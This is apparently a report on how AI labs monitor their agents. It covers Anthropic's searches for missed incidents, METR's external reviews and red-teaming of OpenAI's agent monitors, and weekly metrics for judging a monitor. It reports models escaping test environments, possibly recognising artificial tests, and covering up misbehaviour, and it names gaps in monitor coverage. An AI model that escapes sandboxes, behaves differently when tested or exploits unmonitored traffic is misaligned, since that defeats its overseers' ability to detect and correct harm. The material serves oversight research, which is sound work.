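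Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the rest, roughly 380 came from people whose job was to attack the model, and 62 came from others. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the attack transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Thirty clean transcripts give little reassurance because, by roughly the rule of three, as many as about 35 of the 380 could still have been genuine attempts to get help with a weapon. This possibility matters because Anthropic itself says a malicious person could probably have been hired to attack its models. The search also doesn't estimate how much Sonnet 5 missed. That would require a random sample of the exchanges it didn't flag.

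Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also now thinks it more likely that there are other gaps of this kind that it doesn't know about. Its February risk report did not cover the contractor platforms, and Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

The missed cybersecurity incident had a different cause. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic looked for similar cases in its own evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July and identified three incidents by the next day. Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives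 asked the company in a letter which models and periods the runs covered, and whether it could affirm that there had been no other incidents.

There was a fourth, from January. To work quickly, Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Those runs were not among the 141,006 scanned, so better scanning could not have corrected the mistake. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

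Anthropic's wider search of 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding the four known incidents again was a sensible check, but a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Reading a sample of the 472 million transcripts that the initial scan passed over wouldn't settle much either. Even if 3,000 of them had nothing wrong, there could still be about 470,000 bad ones. Planting altered copies of the known incidents among the transcripts, in places the search might not cover, would be a more informative test.

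### What outside reviewers can check

An outside reviewer who sees only the company's own report can judge whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but is unlikely to find traffic that the evidence leaves out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

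In March, with somewhat more access, METR had identified specific gaps. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommended raising the coverage of Claude Code monitoring from 10% to nearly 100%, testing the review processes by attacking them, and keeping some tests that nobody may tune a model against. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. One of its main doubts was that models can probably recognise artificial test scenarios, which would make good behaviour in them weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

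Outsiders with deeper access can measure things for themselves. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe three weeks in which they could read OpenAI's code and the monitor's configuration, and interview about a dozen OpenAI staff. One of their main aims was to estimate how much agent activity the monitor covered. Exercises of this kind found weaknesses at both OpenAI and Anthropic, although METR (2026) judged that none of the weaknesses at Anthropic severely undermined the main claims of the company's risk report.

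Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

### Figures to track from week to week

Between full tests, a few routine figures can show that something has changed. A change in most of these figures could have either a harmless or a worrying explanation, so the company needs a way to tell which.

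**Band width** is the share of cases that score between the two thresholds, which is 1.9% at the invented company. If it grows to 3% while the thresholds stay the same, the number of uncertain cases rises by more than half. The agents may have started a new kind of work, or the monitor may have changed, perhaps because a supplier updated the model behind it. Rescoring a fixed set of old cases every day shows which happened, because those scores move only if the monitor has changed. A narrower band needs the same check because, although it saves reviewers' time, it can also mean that harmful cases have started to score below the lower threshold, whether or not scores visibly cluster there.

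**Queue age** should include the cases still waiting. If reviewers take the most valuable cases first, closed cases may have waited half an hour on average while others have waited for weeks. If the age of the oldest case rises every day, the team has too little time or the band is too wide. If queue age falls without extra staff or a drop in arrivals, the detection rate on test cases should show whether reviewers are approving cases too quickly.

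**Overturn rate** is the share of flagged cases that reviewers decide are harmless. At the invented company, 187 of the 203 daily cases are harmless, so the normal rate is about 92%. If it rises to 98%, reviewers are finding about 4 harmful actions a day instead of 16, either because there is less harm or because they have stopped looking closely. If it falls to 80%, harm may have increased, or reviewers may have started calling whatever the monitor flags harmful. To check whether the reviewers' standard has changed, a second reviewer can judge a random sample of the same cases without seeing the first decisions.

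**Time to detection** is more useful when split into stages than when reported as one number. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, so a faster monitor would have made almost no difference. Timing should also start when the action happens. When contractors used a stolen key to reach Anthropic's models, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but they had already had access for several weeks, and the warning came from outside the company.

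The average detection time for known incidents can also mislead. Finding January's break-in in August raised Anthropic's average, even though the search that followed improved its monitoring. Test cases avoid this problem because the company knows when each one began and counts the ones nobody detects.

The **unmonitored share** of traffic limits how much harm the system can catch. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the monitor could cover 99.2% of internal traffic from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. For other internal agents that reached the stronger models directly through OpenAI's API, the estimate was only 75–94%, with considerable uncertainty. At 75–94% coverage, a system that catches 42% of the harm in the traffic it monitors would catch about 32–40% of all harm, and less if the harm was concentrated in the unmonitored traffic.

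A rising unmonitored share usually means somebody has started running agents in a new way without connecting it to the monitor. The company can notice this only if it counts total traffic independently of the monitor, for example from records of computing use. For the contractor platforms, those records would have shown about 400,000 exchanges a day, while the monitoring log showed none.
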